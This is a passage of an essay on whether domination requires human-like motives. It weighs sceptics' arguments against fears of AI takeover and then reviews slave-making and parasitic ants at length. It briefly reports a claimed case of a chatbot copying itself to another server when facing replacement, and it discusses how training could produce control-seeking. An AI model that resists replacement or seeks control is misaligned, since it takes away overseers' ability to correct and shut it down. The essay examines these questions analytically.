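# Does domination require human-like motives? Evidence from social parasites, animal hierarchies, bacteria and trained machines

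## The objection that fear of AI takeover projects human motives

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. Estimates of its likelihood range from negligible to alarming, and part of the disagreement is over whether a machine would want power. Several prominent scientists argue that it would not. They say people seek power because humans evolved as social primates with a desire for it, and that anyone who expects the same of a machine is mistaking a human trait for a general feature of intelligence.

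The objection includes the claim that domination requires something like human psychology, which applies to nature as well as to machines. Biologists know many cases in which one organism controls another or keeps it from food and space, and some of the dominant organisms have tiny brains or none. These cases can show which parts of the objection are sound, but not what AI will do.

### What the sceptics argue

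The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of the objection in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that stories of machine tyranny "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He starts from the computational theory of mind, which treats beliefs as a kind of information, thinking as a kind of computation, and motivation as a kind of feedback and control. On this view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that ability does not supply the goal. Pinker attributes the despots in human history to natural selection working on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He finds it telling that people who predict an AI catastrophe seldom imagine an AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems but with no wish to rule.

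The later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* strengthens the objection by explaining why clever people would make this error. Pinker argues that human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which is competitive, so in our brains reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". We know of no other species as intelligent as our own, and anyone who generalises from our case alone will assume that intelligence always comes with such goals. Pinker replies that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into megalomaniacs.

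Both essays also make other arguments, about the common sense of engineers and the speed of progress. In 2015 Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of time for corrections. That forecast has held up badly, but the argument about motives does not depend on it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador took a more biological line in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They liken intelligence to horns or claws, which can help an animal win a contest without giving it the wish to enter one. The wish, in their account, has a history. Natural selection favours whatever survives and propagates, nervous systems come to carry survival as an instinct, and in some species that instinct leads to an impulse to dominate. AI never went through the selection, so it acquired neither the instinct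 nor the impulse, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. (Their supporting remarks on orangutans, elephants and testosterone belong with the evidence on animal hierarchies.)

LeCun has since based the argument more on social life than on survival. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that evolution made humans a social species with a hierarchy and gave them drives for dominance or submission. In another post, reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he added that those drives have "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", since the smartest person in a company is often not the boss. He thinks chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives. In February 2026 he told a conference in India that humans desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing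 superintelligence* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them", which he said nobody will, of course, do. LeCun and Manyika (2026), an interview in *Learning Abstractions*, describes future AI as a staff of research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientists directing them but still take orders.

The argument has changed since 2019. The original argument was that AI would have no drive to dominate because it did not evolve by natural selection. The later version relies on AI assistants having hardwired drives "to submit and not dominate", so it depends on whether engineers can put a chosen drive into a machine and keep others out.

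Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the most detailed account of why a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, would have no drives. Heylighen starts with the living cell, which keeps producing its own parts, a property the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named autopoiesis. To do this, a cell must keep taking in food and energy and expelling waste, and it dies if this is interrupted. Heylighen argues that value originates in this fragility, because whatever sustains the process is good for the organism and whatever threatens it is bad. In this account, natural selection has given organisms a drive towards what is good for them. Competition for scarce resources adds a drive to take as much as possible and keep rivals from the rest, which Heylighen sees as the source of pecking orders, coups and wars.

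On this account, a language model has none of the machinery. It produces answers but not its own components. A data centre's staff and hardware supply its electricity, and if the supply failed, the model would stop without doing anything to restore it. Its goals come from the user's prompt. Because people keep the AI systems that please them, Heylighen expects selection on AI to produce flatterers, the opposite of dominators. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who works in the same tradition, takes a similar view in the April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* Di Paolo says that to care about its survival, a machine would need something like a real body that could fail, with parts that depend on one another and on their surroundings. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it rests. Such a robot might ask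 whether a job could wait until the next day.

In September 2026, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had challenged him to a public debate, Pinker (2026) stood by his judgement in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that no compelling argument puts the ceiling at the human level. That point concerns capability, and one could accept it and still ask why a more capable machine would want to rule. In late November, Michael Shermer (2026) opened a podcast episode with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, with much the same question, whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

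### Three claims that travel together

At least three different claims run through these texts, sometimes within a single paragraph:

- **(a)** Intelligence does not by itself bring a wish to dominate.
- **(b)** Domination comes from the psychology of humans or other social mammals.
- **(c)** Domination arises only by natural selection, which AI did not undergo.

Claim (a) is by far the safest, and many people who fear a takeover already accept it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could in theory have any goal, however trivial or bizarre. Pinker's line "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" expresses the same idea. But people who fear a takeover draw the opposite conclusion from Pinker's, because the idea also implies that intelligence does not bring good goals.

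The feared scenarios also do not always involve ambition. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI spreads factories and solar panels around human settlements and kills the inhabitants once it finds them "too much of an impediment". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker's talk of an "alpha-male lust for domination" misses this argument. A proof of (a) would not affect Hinton's reasoning. Whether control is a useful means to most goals is a separate question, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that it is, arguing that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not begin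 by accumulating the world's resources.

Unlike the other sceptics, Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis. He argues that an intelligence facing an unmanageable number of options needs values to pick out what is relevant, and that language models get both their values and their knowledge from human writing. He and Pinker thus reach the same reassuring conclusion from incompatible premises. But a model that absorbs human values from human texts could also absorb ambition and rivalry. Heylighen answers that authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, and that the texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or for overthrowing an elected government. This answer seems hasty, because his own paper mentions coups, poisonings and conspiracies, as any history of Rome would, and a disapproving account of a coup still describes how one is carried out. A machine might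 therefore acquire human motives without having evolved.

Pinker and LeCun trace human ambition to our origins as primates or social mammals, which is surely right at least in part. But their conclusion that machines without those origins will not seek control follows only if the drive to control has no other source. The argument therefore needs the exclusive version of claim (b), that only primates or social mammals can dominate, though neither writer states this explicitly. One wild species that dominates others with a quite different inner life would be enough to refute that version.

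No wild species can refute (c), because natural selection shaped them all. An ant colony that lives off stolen workers counts against (b), and if anything it lends (c) some support, being one more instance of natural selection producing domination. To test (c) one has to leave wild nature, for animals and plants that people breed, programs that evolve inside a computer, agents that engineers train, and mathematical models of an ideal planner. These cases are fewer than the biological ones and more artificial. That is a pity, since (c) is the claim that would do most to reassure if it were true. (Some writers attack it from the other end and expect natural selection to act on AI systems too.)

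### Describing control without assuming a motive

Pinker and LeCun treat domination mainly as something an agent desires. That makes it hard to ask whether domination can occur without desire, so it helps to describe the behaviour before asking about the internal states behind it. *Control-seeking* is behaviour that reliably gains or keeps the power to determine what another party does or gets, whatever internal process produces it. *Domination* is lasting control of another party's behaviour, labour or access to resources that benefits the controller and harms the other party. A *motive* is an internal state, such as a wish or a drive, that makes an individual pursue an outcome.

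By these definitions, a forest tree that closes the canopy over its smaller neighbours dominates them, because it takes their light for decades and benefits from doing so, even though it has no motives. A sceptic could fairly object that definitions this broad settle the argument in advance, since nobody fears trees. The objection has some merit, because the takeover that people fear would need control that adjusts when the other side resists, and a tree's control hardly adjusts at all. Showing that domination can occur without motives is therefore only a first step. It matters at least as much how flexible the control is and how much internal machinery that flexibility requires.

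The same definitions show the limits of the argument from autopoiesis, in which Heylighen and Di Paolo ask whether a machine could care about its own continuation. In 2025 Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when it faced replacement, and he took this as a sign that it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine objects that the researchers had ordered the chatbot to pursue its assigned goal no matter what, and that a planted email had explained how the copying might work. This is a good objection to Hinton's claim about what the chatbot wanted, but it does not dispute that the chatbot copied itself.

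### Two kinds of cause, and more than one kind of selection

An animal bites into a bitter berry and spits it out. The *proximate cause* is the mechanism at work inside the animal at that moment, in which a taste receptor sends a nerve signal that triggers a reflex. The *ultimate cause* is the reason the behaviour spread, which is that bitter fruit is often poisonous and animals that swallowed it had fewer offspring. The animal doesn't need to know anything about poison. Heylighen uses this example and calls taste a substitute for natural selection, because it makes the animal reject the berry before the berry can kill it.

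Claim (b) is about proximate causes, of which Pinker's testosterone-sensitive circuits would be one. Claim (c) is about ultimate causes. The same advantage, more surviving offspring, can lead to very different mechanisms in different lineages. A biologist who finds no primate-like circuit in a wasp therefore still doesn't know whether the wasp dominates others.

Natural selection is one form of *optimisation*, which broadly means any process that repeatedly keeps what scores better on some measure. In natural selection, inherited differences affect survival and reproduction, and the population changes as a result. A breeder optimises by keeping the calmest dogs or the heaviest wheat. Training adjusts a neural network's internal settings so that responses which scored well become more likely. Heylighen accepts that training and natural selection are related. Following the psychologist B. F.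 Skinner, he describes reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, as a more efficient form of the trial and error that underlies evolution.

He denies that the measure is the same. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction among competitors, while people reward usefulness. This is a serious reply, and it changes what (c) depends on. If domination comes specifically from competing to survive and reproduce, then training a system to be useful should not produce it. If it can come from any measure on which control happens to raise the score, usefulness offers less protection, because keeping resources or getting an obstructive person out of the way might raise that score too. Biology alone cannot decide between these possibilities, since wild organisms have only ever been selected for survival and reproduction.

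Heylighen also gives a reason to distrust LeCun's word "hardwire". He argues that most human values are implicit and that people cannot state them fully, so nobody can program them explicitly into a machine, and models acquire their preferences through training instead. If so, a designer's decision not to install a drive to dominate protects less than LeCun suggests. Training might produce control-seeking that nobody specified, as it already does with manners. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

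### Five questions for every case

A raiding ant and a trained program have so little in common that a comparison needs the same questions for both.

1. What does the controller control? It may be another party's movements, its labour, its food or its living space.
2. By what mechanism? Force, chemical signals, deception and plain exclusion all occur.
3. With what inner equipment? This covers anything from a single chemical pathway to a brain that plans, and it is the question that tests (b).
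4. What selected for the behaviour? The answer may be natural selection, a breeder, a training score or, for an idealised planner, nothing at all, and it is what tests (c).
5. What limits the control?

A forest tree controls light by growing above its neighbours and spreading its leaves. It has no nerves, and does this using pigments that respond to light and hormones that direct growth. Taller trees caught more light and left more seed. The resources needed to grow wood and the difficulty of lifting water to a high crown limit how tall trees grow.

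Control-seeking can arise without ambition, but we can't infer from this how far it will go. People on both sides of the AI debate tend to give that question little attention, though it may matter most in practice. A controller usually depends on what it controls, and the controlled party has its own reasons to resist, so the outcome can range from total subjection to an uneasy truce.

### Words that bring the motives back

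Biological terms make all this harder than necessary. Textbooks describe slave-making ants and queens, and biologists use the word "mafia" for cuckoos that wreck the nests of birds that throw out the cuckoos' eggs. "Slave" implies a master who knows what he is doing, "queen" implies a court, and "mafia" implies a threat that both parties understand. A reader who takes these words literally will find scheming in an ant's nest because of the vocabulary, and so cannot use these cases to test (b).

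Biologists have disputed the term "slave-making" for a different reason. Joan Herbers, who studies ants, argued in *BioScience* in 2007 that it is a racially loaded metaphor that scientists should give up, and proposed "pirate ants" instead. Many of her colleagues have kept the older term, which goes back at least to Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The technical term, *dulosis*, has much the same problem, since it comes from the Greek word for slave. "Pirate" may well address Herbers's concern, which was the metaphor's effect on people, but it still implies human motives.

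The usual terms, such as "slave-making" and "queen", let readers find the research, and defining them strictly removes most of the harm. Slave-making means taking another colony's young, which grow up to work for the colony that took them. A queen is a female that lays eggs, and in most ant colonies she does not direct the other ants.

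## Ants that raid other colonies for workers

Slave-making is rare among ants, but it has evolved many times. Czechowski and Godzińska (2014), in *Enslaved ants*, count a little over 60 slave-making species, about 0.5% of known ant species. Romiguier, Rolland and colleagues (2018), in *Phylogenomics of palearctic Formica species suggests a single origin of temporary parasitism*, report nine separate origins, in two of the 21 ant subfamilies.

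These ants closely fit the definition of domination. The raiders live off their captives' labour for the captives' entire adult lives, and the colony that raised the captives gets nothing in return. Raiding is therefore a good first test of claim (b), that domination comes from the psychology of humans or other social mammals.

### A raid, step by step

Raids by *Temnothorax americanus*, a small North American ant, are easy to follow because each nest holds few raiders. *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles* (Feldmeyer, Elsner and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of about five raider workers per nest for this species and two raiding relatives, compared with about fifty workers in a host nest. The raiders are active only in the raiding season, and captives do the foraging and nursing.

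In summer, a lone scout leaves the nest to look for a colony of a related *Temnothorax* species. When it finds one, it returns home to recruit other raiders, and together they invade the host nest. Feldmeyer and colleagues induced this behaviour in plastic boxes of 30 by 40 centimetres by first keeping the colonies at 25°C with 14 hours of light a day for a week.

*T. americanus* raiders are badly outnumbered and rely more on chemicals than on fighting. They release a pheromone (a chemical signal that changes another animal's behaviour) that makes the defenders panic instead of organising a defence or an orderly evacuation. Biologists call this a "propaganda" pheromone, another term that implies a human purpose. *Comparative analyses of co-evolving host-parasite associations reveal unique gene expression patterns* (Alleman, Feldmeyer and Foitzik, 2018) lists the Dufour's gland, near the sting,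 among the sources of the chemicals that raiders use on their hosts.

In the confusion the raiders pick up larvae and pupae and carry them home. A pupa, an ant in the stage between larva and adult, needs no feeding and will soon be a worker. The host colony loses much of its next generation, and often some of its workers or its queen die defending the nest.

The two relatives also raid host colonies, but they use other methods. *T. duloticus* stings most of the defenders to death, which can wipe out host colonies locally. *T. pilagens* sometimes enters a colony without a fight, apparently because the hosts don't recognise it as an enemy. It can then lead adult workers away as well as take brood. If the hosts attack, it stings them.

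*Polyergus*, the Amazon or kidnapper ants of the northern hemisphere, raid in columns and on a far larger scale. A colony of the European species *P. rufescens* can contain more than 2,000 raiders, and in *Polyergus* nests 70 to 90% of the workers are captives. One colony may bring home 14,000 pupae in a season. A single nest can therefore hold more than ten thousand captives, while a free colony of *Formica fusca*, one of the most common hosts, usually has a few hundred workers.

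### Why the captives work

The raiders do not have to force a captive to work. Each ant colony has its own smell, which comes largely from waxy hydrocarbons on the ants' bodies. A young adult learns the smell around it soon after it emerges from the pupa, and from then on treats ants with that smell as nestmates. This normally directs its work towards its own family, but a stolen pupa emerges among the raiders, learns the smell there, and does the same work for them. *Reference genome of the kidnapper ant, Polyergus mexicanus* lists foraging, nest digging and brood care among the jobs that *Formica* captives do in a *Polyergus* nest.

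*P. rufescens* workers that grew up away from their colony still developed a coat of hydrocarbons close to that of their main host, so they do not need to get their whole disguise from their captives.

Czechowski and Godzińska collected many observations of how strong the attachment is. Captives of several species join raids and fight free ants of their own species, possibly including former nestmates. *F. fusca* is normally mild, but captives in a *Polyergus* nest become unusually aggressive and fight hard on the raiders' side. *F. fusca* captives in nests of another raider, *Formica sanguinea*, rescued *F. sanguinea* nestmates that ant lion larvae had seized. They did not rescue captives of their own species, and *F. fusca* workers from free colonies did not rescue any ants.

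An ant that works for whatever smells like the nest it emerged in will end up working for raiders, and it needs no loyalty or thoughts about home to do so. The raiders do not need to know that they are exploiting a learning process, either. Biologists do talk about captives as if they had such thoughts. ScienceAlert quotes the ant researcher Christian Rabeling as saying that captives "think they are right at home", which is fair as a description of what they do.

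Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* reports new research in which ants kept updating their sense of who was a nestmate throughout adulthood, not just early in life, and learned to tolerate foreigners after repeated exposure. This might help explain how *T. pilagens* can absorb captives taken as adults.

### Raiders that can live alone and raiders that cannot

*F. sanguinea*, the blood-red ant, is a facultative slave-maker, meaning its colonies can manage without captives. In *F. subnuda*, a North American relative with the same habits, the captives' extra labour can go into raising more young queens and males, so a colony that raids can leave more descendants. *Polyergus* and *T. americanus* are obligate slave-makers, and their colonies die without captives.

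When experimenters removed the captives from nests of both kinds, *F. sanguinea* workers were feeding themselves and caring for their brood within 30 days. *Polyergus* workers could not care for theirs, and many of the workers died. *Polyergus* workers have also lost the skill of grooming fungal spores off pupae, which ants do to protect them from disease. *F. sanguinea* workers do this whether or not a host worker is present. In filmed trials, *P. rufescens* workers never groomed an infected pupa, and the fungus broke out at almost twice the rate when no *F. fusca* host worker was present.

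So the more specialised raider has more captives and is less able to do without them. This dependence limits its control, because an obligate raider that destroyed all the host colonies within reach would lose its own supply of workers. Some of these raiders are also scarce. *Novel Worker‐Like Behavior Observed in Gynes of the Social Parasite Tetramorium microgyna* (2026) notes that the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists *Harpagoxenus sublaevis*, the European robber ant, as vulnerable, though its dependence on hosts may not be the reason.

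### Raiders have fewer receptors than their hosts

In *Convergent Loss of Chemoreceptors across Independent Origins of Slave-Making in Ants*, Jongepier, Séguret and colleagues (2021) found that raiding ants have lost many of the chemoreceptors ants normally have, although one might expect an animal that controls others to need extra equipment. They sequenced the genomes of eight species. Three were raiders (*T. americanus*, *T. ravouxi* and *H. sublaevis*) from lineages that evolved raiding independently, three were the main hosts of those raiders, and two were related ants that neither raid nor serve as hosts. The last two give an idea of what the raiders' ancestors were like.

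The team then searched each genome for the genes of two kinds of chemical receptor. Odorant receptors detect smells, including those ants use to recognise and communicate with one another. Gustatory receptors detect tastes and matter most in finding food. The team did much of the work by hand and found 3,718 receptor genes across the eight species.

The raiders had an average of 311 odorant receptor genes, while every other species had more than 400. The gap was wider for taste receptor genes, of which the raiders kept roughly half. Hosts and the two unexploited species had similar numbers, so the difference comes almost entirely from raiders losing genes rather than hosts gaining them.

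Jongepier and colleagues also tested whether the three lineages lost the *same* genes. They sorted the receptor genes into groups of corresponding genes from different species, counted the groups in which all three raiders had lost a gene, and compared that count with the number expected by chance. If the three raiders have losses in fractions *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of the groups, and the losses are independent, then all three should have losses in a fraction *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ of the groups.

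| | Odorant receptors | Taste receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in each of the three raiders | 308–315 | 41–52 |
| Genes in each of the five other species | 403–421 | 91–128 |
| Groups of corresponding genes | 307 | 72 |
| Groups with a loss in all three raiders | 18 | 13 |
| Number expected by chance | about 5 | about 10 |

The overlap for odorant receptors was more than three times what chance predicts (*p* ≈ 0.000004), while the overlap for taste receptors was close to chance. There were fewer taste groups, which makes an excess harder to detect, but a statistical check indicated that this does not explain the difference. No group had a loss in all three host species.

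Captives do the foraging, so a broken taste gene does a raider little harm, and such genes decay more or less at random. That explains the taste result, but not the overlap in odorant receptor losses. Certain receptors may have become useless in any raiding species, so that each lineage lost the same ones. Jongepier and colleagues doubt that this is enough to explain the overlap, because losses in only two of the three raiders showed no pattern beyond chance.

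Another proposed explanation for the losses is that some receptors became harmful. A raider that could still tell its own brood from stolen brood might reject the pupae on which its colony depends. A worker that responded normally to its queen's scent might not lay eggs, whereas workers in raiding species lay many. The shared losses were concentrated in four old receptor families, including the one that biologists most often link to ant social life. This fits the explanation well, but nobody can test it by measuring what the lost genes did for an early raider. I consider the losses well established, but their benefit to raiders is still a good guess.

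Some of the receptors that remain are under stronger selection in raiders than in hosts, perhaps because raiders use them to find host nests or to communicate during an attack. So raiders have lost many abilities but kept or sharpened a few.

### What the ants do and do not show about motives

Raiding ants refute the exclusive version of claim (b), that only primates or social mammals can dominate. The ancestors of ants and primates diverged more than 500 million years ago, and ants raid host nests without the primate brain circuits to which Pinker attributed human despots. The raiders are also all female, which does not fit Pinker's link between domination and male psychology.

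Gene studies of the three North American *Temnothorax* raiders make it unlikely that raiding depends on one special mechanism. Feldmeyer and colleagues compared over 5,000 genes in the raiders and their hosts, and found signs that natural selection had favoured changes in 211 genes in *T. americanus*, 54 in *T. duloticus* and 38 in *T. pilagens*. Only one of these genes was common to all three species, which is less overlap than chance would produce. Alleman and colleagues measured which genes were active during a raid and outside the raiding season. The activity of a few genes was linked to raiding in all three species, but no broader biological function was. The species' gene activity was much more similar outside the season, when the raiders do very little.

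This result is compatible with the shared receptor losses if raiders tend to lose the same parts of ordinary social life while each lineage evolves its own method of attack. Stinging the defenders and making them panic achieve the same result, and a species can evolve either method.

The evidence supports the conclusion that whatever drive the raiders have need not include a wish to rule, or any idea of ruling. It doesn't show that control can arise without any motive, because a motive, as defined earlier, can be as simple as a drive, and something inside a scout makes it search for a host nest in summer and recruit others when it finds one. The evidence also doesn't reveal what a raider experiences, if anything. Jongepier and colleagues read DNA from pupae, and a creature with 311 odorant receptor genes could have a rich inner life or none.

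LeCun's later argument traces domination to life in social groups, and it could still hold for ants because they are highly social. Raiding even depends on social behavior, since it works only on a species whose workers will feed and clean any young that smell right. The ants are therefore evidence against the view that only mammals dominate others, but not against the view that only social animals do.

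### How raiding may have begun

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin suggested that raiding began as hunting. Many ants eat the brood of other ants. If a colony stored more stolen pupae than it ate, some would accidentally survive, emerge and start to work. If their work benefited the colony more than eating them would have, selection would favour colonies that stole pupae to keep as workers. Some raiders still eat part of the brood they steal, which makes this account plausible, although they could have acquired the habit later.

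Felix Santschi proposed a different intermediate step, temporary parasitism, in which a young queen enters a host colony, replaces its queen and uses the host workers to raise her first daughters. The colony starts with workers of two species, and raids would then replace the host workers as they die. William Morton Wheeler disagreed because he thought temporary parasitism had evolved several times in *Formica* without leading to raiding.

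A third group of explanations starts with ant colonies that occupy several nests and carry brood between them. Alfred Buschinger suggested that this behavior developed into stealing brood from other colonies. Thomas Alloway proposed that territorial fights also played a part, with the winners carrying off the losers' brood, at first within their own species and later from others.

To choose between these accounts, biologists need a family tree from which they can work out which habits came first. Romiguier and colleagues built one for 16 European and Asian species, most of them *Formica*, from 945 genes. Free-living species occupy the oldest branches. The temporary parasites and the raider *F. sanguinea* form a single branch, with the highest possible statistical support. The simplest reading is that temporary parasitism arose once, in a common ancestor, and that raiding came later in a lineage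 that already had it, which favours Santschi's account over Wheeler's. In a rougher tree of 41 species, based on one gene, American raiders of the *F. sanguinea* group sit with the European one, so raiding probably arose only once within *Formica*.

Borowiec, Cover and Rabeling (2020), in *The evolution of social parasitism in Formica ants*, reached a compatible result with species from around the world. About half of all *Formica* species are social parasites, and in their evolutionary tree the parasites descend from an ancestor that could no longer found a colony on its own. The more elaborate forms of parasitism can develop from simpler ones. According to ScienceAlert's report on this work, the common ancestor of living *Formica* ants lived about 26 million years ago, that of the temporary parasites lived about 16 million years ago, and raiding appeared roughly two million years later.

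The order of events does not show what caused raiding to evolve. Wood ants belong to the same branch as *F. sanguinea* and found colonies by temporary parasitism, but they never became slave-makers. Parasitic founding may therefore make raiding easier, but it is not enough to produce it. Many ants on this branch also live in several connected nests, as Buschinger's account requires, and Romiguier and colleagues point out that their tree supports that account too. Darwin's hunting hypothesis also remains possible, because the first captives in a lineage of temporary parasites could have been pupae that were not eaten.

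An evolutionary tree of *Formica* also provides little evidence about *T. americanus*. Raiding evolved at least five times in the part of the ant family that includes *T. americanus*, and it may have developed differently each time. *T. americanus* split from its free-living ancestors between 12 and 22 million years ago, so there has been a lot of time for the early stages to disappear.

Living species that steal brood without being full-time raiders may therefore be as informative as evolutionary trees. *Measuring competition coefficients in an ant community* (2025) describes one such species, a *Diacamma* ant on the Japanese island of Okinawa. Each colony has 30 to 300 workers and occupies one nest. Colonies steal pupae from neighbouring colonies of the same species, and the ants that emerge work for the colony that took them. Workers attack unrelated ants of their species that come near,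 perhaps because of these thefts. This behaviour is close to the stage that Alloway imagined, and it shows that brood theft does not require a colony with several nests, at least when the victims are of the same species and their young fit in easily.

### How captives resist

Biologists long believed that a stolen ant was completely lost to its own kind. Czechowski and Godzińska gathered evidence against this from more than a century of observations and sorted it into four kinds of "rebellion". That term, which others also use, carries the same risk as "slave". None of the cases requires the ant to know it is a captive.

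Captives of *T. americanus* often bite raiders and drag them out of the nest, and some raiders lose parts of their legs or antennae. But while one captive attacks a raider, others feed and groom that same raider, and the attacker is friendly to the other raiders.

**Reproduction.** Ant workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Captives seldom reproduce this way, because the raiders or their queen usually prevent it. Czechowski divided a mixed colony of *F. sanguinea* and *F. fusca* in two. No *F. fusca* males appeared in the half with the *F. sanguinea* queen, while 53 grew to adulthood in the queenless half. Captives of *H. sublaevis* lay eggs even when the raiders' queen is present. The raiders respond by attacking the captives, and most of the eggs are lost, some to other captives.

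Susanne Foitzik and Alexandra Achenbach reported in 2009 that captive ants in *T. americanus* colonies destroyed up to two thirds of the raiders' female brood. The captives killed pupae that would have become workers or queens, or carried them out of the nest and left them there. This is the most damaging form of resistance in a normal raider colony because it reduces the next generation of raiders.

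**Escape.** In the Białowieża Forest in Poland, Czechowski watched a large *P. rufescens* colony whose *F. fusca* captives had spread into small satellite nests one to four metres from the main one. Twice a young *F. fusca* queen appeared in these nests, which could have been the start of an independent colony. The *P. rufescens* workers raided the satellites and carried the captives back, as many as 2,000 to 3,000 in an afternoon, and the captives did not resist. The following year he found at least six small *F. fusca* nests farther away, probably those of escaped captives. Some had brood of their own, and all were in an area that a wood-ant trail had previously closed to the raiders. The raiders found these nests too and took about 200 larvae and pupae, but they recovered only about 50 adults.

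The Białowieża raids are the best example among these ants of a colony responding when it loses control of its workers. Each raid began exactly like an ordinary one, and an earlier observer of similar behaviour thought that the raiders had attacked their own outlying nest by mistake. A rule as simple as "raid nearby nests that smell of *F. fusca*, and carry home any adult that smells of our colony" might produce what looks like a hunt for runaways. Czechowski inferred that the raids serve to hold the colony together, and he may be right about their effect even if no ant has that aim.

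Captives of *F. sanguinea* have taken over whole colonies, but only with an experimenter's help. In Poland and Finland, Czechowski created 21 mixed colonies by adding large numbers of wood-ant pupae to *F. sanguinea* nests. In eight of them the wood ants adopted a queen and began to raise brood, and four permanently became pure wood-ant colonies. Raids rarely bring in so many pupae so quickly, and wood ants are not the usual captives of this species. Wood ants also accept many queens at once, whereas *F. sanguinea* normally relies on one laying queen.

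All the reports of brood killing and of direct fighting between captives and raiders come from laboratory nests, while the reports of escapes and takeovers come from the field. James Trager, who has studied *Polyergus* for decades, observed that colonies which last for years outdoors almost always break down in captivity, with the host workers harassing and killing the raiders. Artificial nests may disturb the mixing of odours that ants use to recognise each other. The figure of two thirds is therefore a better guide to what captives can do than to what they usually do in a forest.

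### How resistance can evolve in ants that leave no offspring

Sabotage is hard to explain at first, because a captive that kills raider pupae gains no offspring by doing so. For similar reasons, D. E. Gladstone argued in 1981 that rebellion among captive ants could not evolve.

The usual answer is that captives have relatives outside the nest. A raider colony that loses most of its young females has fewer workers the next summer and raids less. The host colonies nearby then lose less brood, and if some of them contain the captives' kin, they carry copies of the genes behind the killing. Biologists express the condition as Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton. A behaviour that helps relatives can spread if

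*r* × *b* > *c*

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relatives gain, *c* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* is how closely they are related. For a captive that would hardly ever reproduce anyway, *c* is almost zero, so even a small benefit to fairly distant relatives can be enough.

The condition can still fail, because *r* measures relatedness beyond the average for the population. If host queens scattered at random, the neighbours would be no closer kin than any other ants in the population, *r* would be zero, and killing raider brood would bring the captives' genes no advantage. The explanation works only where relatives tend to live near one another and the raiders tend to raid close to their own nest. It also predicts that captives kill most readily in such places.

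The killing may have started in host nests taken over by a *T. americanus* queen, where the original workers live alongside her brood. In one young colony like this, the host workers tended the raider pupae and then killed every worker that emerged. Some host workers in these nests may still have brood of their own family to protect, so selection could favour the ability to detect and destroy raider young. Stolen workers would inherit the same ability. Raider pupae differ chemically from host pupae, and captives could use this difference to recognise them.

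Both explanations are compatible with a later experiment on *T. longispinosus* captives, in which raider brood survived worst in groups with few captives. If the captives were staging a revolt that depended on their numbers, the brood should have survived worst in groups with many captives.

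## Ants and bees that take over another colony from within

Many social parasites move into another colony's nest rather than carrying its workers home as raiding ants do, and a single female can end up with the whole colony's labour. In *Novel Insights Into the Life History, Taxonomy, Host Use, and Biogeography*, Rabeling, Casadei‐Ferreira and colleagues (2026) report about 400 known socially parasitic ant species and estimate that social parasitism evolved separately at least 91 times in ants. These species include slave-makers, temporary parasites and inquilines, which live permanently in the host's nest and usually have no workers of their own.

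A lone invading queen cannot overpower the workers of an established nest, so she has to change how they respond to her and to their own queen. Both responses depend largely on smell.

### How odours run a colony

Each worker in an ant colony responds to chemicals from the ants around it, and thousands of these responses together produce the colony's order. *Multi‐Omics Analysis Reveals TO Gene's Association With Food Selection and Lifespan* distinguishes releaser pheromones, which trigger behaviour at once, from primer pheromones, which slowly change the receiver's body. The alarm pheromone that ants give off during an attack is a releaser, while queens produce both kinds.

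In fire ants, a queen's chemicals alone can trigger the first kind of response. When experimenters put extracts from a mated queen's venom sac on lifeless objects, workers gathered around the objects and left brood beside them. According to *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant*, a blend of three compounds from the extract was enough to draw a retinue of workers to a dummy queen.

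The slower effect is on reproduction. Ant workers rarely produce sons while a fertile queen is present, and queens seldom enforce this by attacking them. In the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, a single waxy hydrocarbon from the queen helps keep workers sterile. *Conserved queen pheromones in bumblebees* lists seven species of social insect in which synthetic versions of such hydrocarbons affected the workers' ovaries.

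Biologists disagree about whether a queen controls her workers in this way. A worker is more closely related to her own sons (*r* = 0.5) than to the queen's sons (*r* = 0.25), so she seems to lose by not laying eggs. *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants* sets out two explanations: the pheromone may suppress workers against their own genetic interest, or it may be a reliable sign that the queen is fertile, and workers respond because raising her brood benefits them genetically. Only the first would count as domination as defined earlier. The difference hardly matters for a parasite, because the workers already respond to the chemical in both cases.

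### Entering the nest

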